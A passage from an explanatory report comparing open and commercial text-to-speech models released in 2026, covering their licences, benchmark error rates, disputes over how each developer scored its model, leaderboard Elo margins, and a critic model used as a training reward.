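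Junyang Lin, the technical lead of the Qwen models, who is listed last on the Qwen3-TTS report, left Alibaba in March 2026, between the two speech releases. There is no known evidence that his departure was connected to the decision to keep the new model closed. Alibaba had also sold Qwen-TTS and Qwen3-TTS-Flash only as services in 2025, while he was still there, so the open release in January looks more like an exception than an established policy that later changed.

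### Open models released after Qwen3-TTS

#### Fish Audio S2

Fish Audio S2, released in March 2026, has much in common with Qwen3-TTS. According to the *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* (2026), its main network is Qwen3-4B, one of Alibaba's language models. This network predicts the first code of each frame, and a small four-layer network predicts the other nine. Fish Audio trained it on more than ten million hours of audio in about 80 languages and dialects, while Alibaba reports at least five million hours for Qwen3-TTS.

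Users can place instructions such as "whisper" or "laugh" at a particular word, and the model can generate a conversation between several speakers in one pass. On an Nvidia H200, the first audio arrives after about 100 milliseconds and the real-time factor (RTF) is 0.195.

#### Higgs Audio v3

The American company Boson AI designed Higgs Audio v3, now called Higgs TTS 3, for voice assistants. LMSYS's *Higgs Audio v3 TTS on SGLang-Omni* (2026) announced software support for it on 4 June. The model's download page, Boson AI's *Higgs TTS 3*, lists 102 languages. It also lists tags for 21 emotions, whispering, singing, pauses and sounds such as coughing.

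The Higgs licence is much stricter than Qwen3-TTS's Apache 2.0. It allows research and non-commercial use but forbids impersonation and cloning anyone's voice without their consent. Creators may earn money from podcasts, videos and audiobooks made with Higgs if they credit the company behind it. A business could build a paid phone assistant on Qwen3-TTS without asking Alibaba, but would have to buy a commercial licence to build one on Higgs.

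#### Ming-3.0

Ant Group, a financial technology affiliate of Alibaba, released five Ming-3.0 speech models on 20 October. TechNode's *Ant Group open-sources Ming-3.0 speech models* (2026) reports that the text-to-speech models can clone voices and design new ones from descriptions. Users can specify the emotion, stressed words and rhythm of a line in a "director mode", according to 凤凰网科技's *蚂蚁百灵开源Ming-3.0语音系列* (2026). Ant already uses the technology in its health app, Afu, and to clone doctors' voices.

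The launch reports include no model sizes, licence terms or test scores. Results for an earlier family, Ming-omni-tts, are only weak evidence of how the new one performs. Ant Group reported error rates of 0.83% in Chinese and 2.02% in English for the larger Ming-omni-tts model on the Seed-TTS benchmark, both higher than those of Qwen3-TTS.

#### The models side by side

The parameter counts for Fish Audio S2 and Higgs come from *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model* (Cai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) and exclude the tokenizers. A dash means no comparable score is available.

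| | Qwen3-TTS 1.7B Base | Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS | Fish Audio S2 | Higgs Audio v3 | Ming-3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released in 2026 | January | July | March | June | October |
| Parameters | 1.7 billion | Not published | 4.6 billion | 4.65 billion | Not confirmed |
| Languages | 10 | 16 | About 80, with dialects | 102 | Not confirmed |
| Access | Open weights, Apache 2.0 | Paid service | Open weights, licence not confirmed | Open weights, mainly non-commercial | Open release, licence not confirmed |
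| Voice cloning | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Seed-TTS error rate, Chinese / English, developer's figures | 0.77 / 1.24% | 0.84 / 1.54% | 0.54 / 0.99% | – | – |
| Seed-TTS average error rate, Boson AI's test | 1.30% | – | 1.31% | 1.11% | – |
| CV3-Eval average error rate, Boson AI's test | 7.73% | – | 4.60% | 4.41% | – |
| MiniMax test error rate, ten shared languages, developer's figures | 1.83% | – | 1.56% | – | – |
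| EmergentTTS win rate, Boson AI's test | 38.8% | – | 43.8% | 53.7% | – |

Fish Audio reports that its S2 model makes fewer errors on Seed-TTS than Qwen3-TTS. But Cai and colleagues found that Fish Audio had prepared the texts for scoring differently. When they ran the test themselves, S2's error rates rose to 1.04% in Chinese and 1.61% in English. Boson AI tested both models under the same rules and found practically no difference.

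On the MiniMax test, Fish Audio S2 had the lower error rate in seven of the ten languages that Qwen3-TTS supports. Qwen3-TTS had a slightly higher average speaker similarity, 0.789 against 0.779. Each company scored its own model, so these small gaps may also come from different scoring rules.

Boson AI also reports an error rate of 27.41% for Qwen3-TTS on all 24 languages of the MiniMax test, compared with 2.74% for Higgs. This mostly reflects languages that Alibaba never trained the model to speak. If Qwen3-TTS scored 1.83% on its ten supported languages, as Alibaba reports, its average on the other 14 would be

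(24 × 27.41 − 10 × 1.83) / 14 = 45.7%

The result is useful to someone who needs Polish or Hindi, and almost irrelevant to someone who needs German.

Qwen3-TTS supports all nine of CV3-Eval's standard languages, so language coverage doesn't explain the gap on that test. Tongyi Lab's figures for Qwen3-TTS average 5.10% across those languages, well below Boson AI's 7.73%. The two probably used different settings or scoring rules. Qwen3-TTS may still trail Higgs on this test, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

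Scores on EmergentTTS can depend heavily on the set-up. The test uses an AI judge to compare each model with a reference system on emotional speech, foreign words and other difficult material. The *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* gives Fish Audio S2 a win rate of 81.9%, after Gemini had rewritten every text with instructions for delivery. Boson AI tested the same model on the original texts and got 43.8%. Boson AI also included a complex pronunciation category that the other result omits, but removing it raises the score only to about 48%. Qwen3-TTS scored 30.0% in that category, ahead of Higgs at 25.1% and Fish Audio S2 at 18.2%.

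Fish Audio S2 also had a lower error rate than Qwen3-TTS on long texts, at 4.38% versus 7.69% in English and 5.95% versus 8.09% in Chinese. Fish Audio capped the texts at roughly three minutes of expected speech, varying the cap by up to 30%, and some texts were far shorter. Qwen's usual 164-second limit could have cut off the longest readings too, unless Fish Audio raised that limit.

### What the leaderboard ranking means

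On 16 July 2026, Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS-Plus had the highest Elo rating on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard of blind votes, at 1,237.

Only the difference between two Elo ratings has a meaning: by the formula given earlier, a lead of 100 points predicts 64% of the votes. A rating also has a margin of error. Tongyi Lab reports 1,427 samples for its model. If each sample is one vote against an equally good rival, the 95% margin is roughly

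1.96 × (400 / ln 10) / √(1,427 / 4) = 18 points

The model's margin of error overlapped with that of the runner-up, Simba 3.2, so the two were statistically tied. Even an 18-point lead would predict that the leader wins only about 53 votes in 100. The model may have lost first place since July.

"Qwen3 TTS" had a rating of 915 in summer 2026, 322 points below the newer model. That gap is far too large to be chance, and with it the newer model would be expected to win 86% of the votes between the two. It is still unclear, though, whether the "Qwen3 TTS" entry refers to the models released in January.

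#### Why it says little about cloning

Listeners normally hear each model's own ready-made voices, so they may prefer one model's clip for its warm speaker or pleasant accent even if both models produce speech equally well. The votes also don't measure voice cloning, because listeners don't compare the clips with a real person's voice.

Ready-made voices can also benefit from training that a voice cloned from a short recording doesn't get. Tongyi Lab describes fine-tuning the whole model on a chosen speaker, then training the sound-producing network further on that speaker alone. If the leaderboard voices were made this way, their rating reflects hours of preparation that a user with a three-second clip can't match.

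#### A ranking with the same voice

While developing Audio8-TTS, an open cloning model with 0.6 billion parameters, Cai and colleagues tested six open systems, including Qwen3-TTS, Fish Audio S2 and Higgs Audio v3. They had the systems clone the same voices and read the same sentences, so differing voices didn't affect the comparison. Listeners then compared the clips in pairs without knowing their source. The votes produced a "quality ladder", with recordings of real people placed at the top.

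This would be a much better guide to cloning than the public leaderboard, but Cai and colleagues do not publish the order of the six systems or the number of listeners. Without the order, readers can't tell whether Qwen3-TTS ranked above or below the newer systems.

They built it to train a "critic", a network that compares a synthetic clip with a real recording of the same sentence and scores how natural it sounds. They trained the critic on clips from Qwen3-TTS and three other systems. To discourage it from basing scores on each system's typical traces instead of the quality of the speech, they made versions of every clip with shorter and shorter pauses. Training lowered a clip's score as its pauses shrank, and brought the scores of all systems closer together once the pauses were gone. The critic also placed Fish Audio S2 and Spark-TTS at their expected levels, although it had not trained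 on either.

The researchers then used the critic's scores as a reward for Audio8-TTS. In an earlier stage, they had rewarded only low error rates and high speaker similarity. That stage cut the average error rate on CV3-Eval from 5.41% to 5.01%, but listeners in a blind test rated the model about the same as before. After training with the critic, the model's Elo rating rose substantially, though the error rate fell only slightly, to 4.86%.
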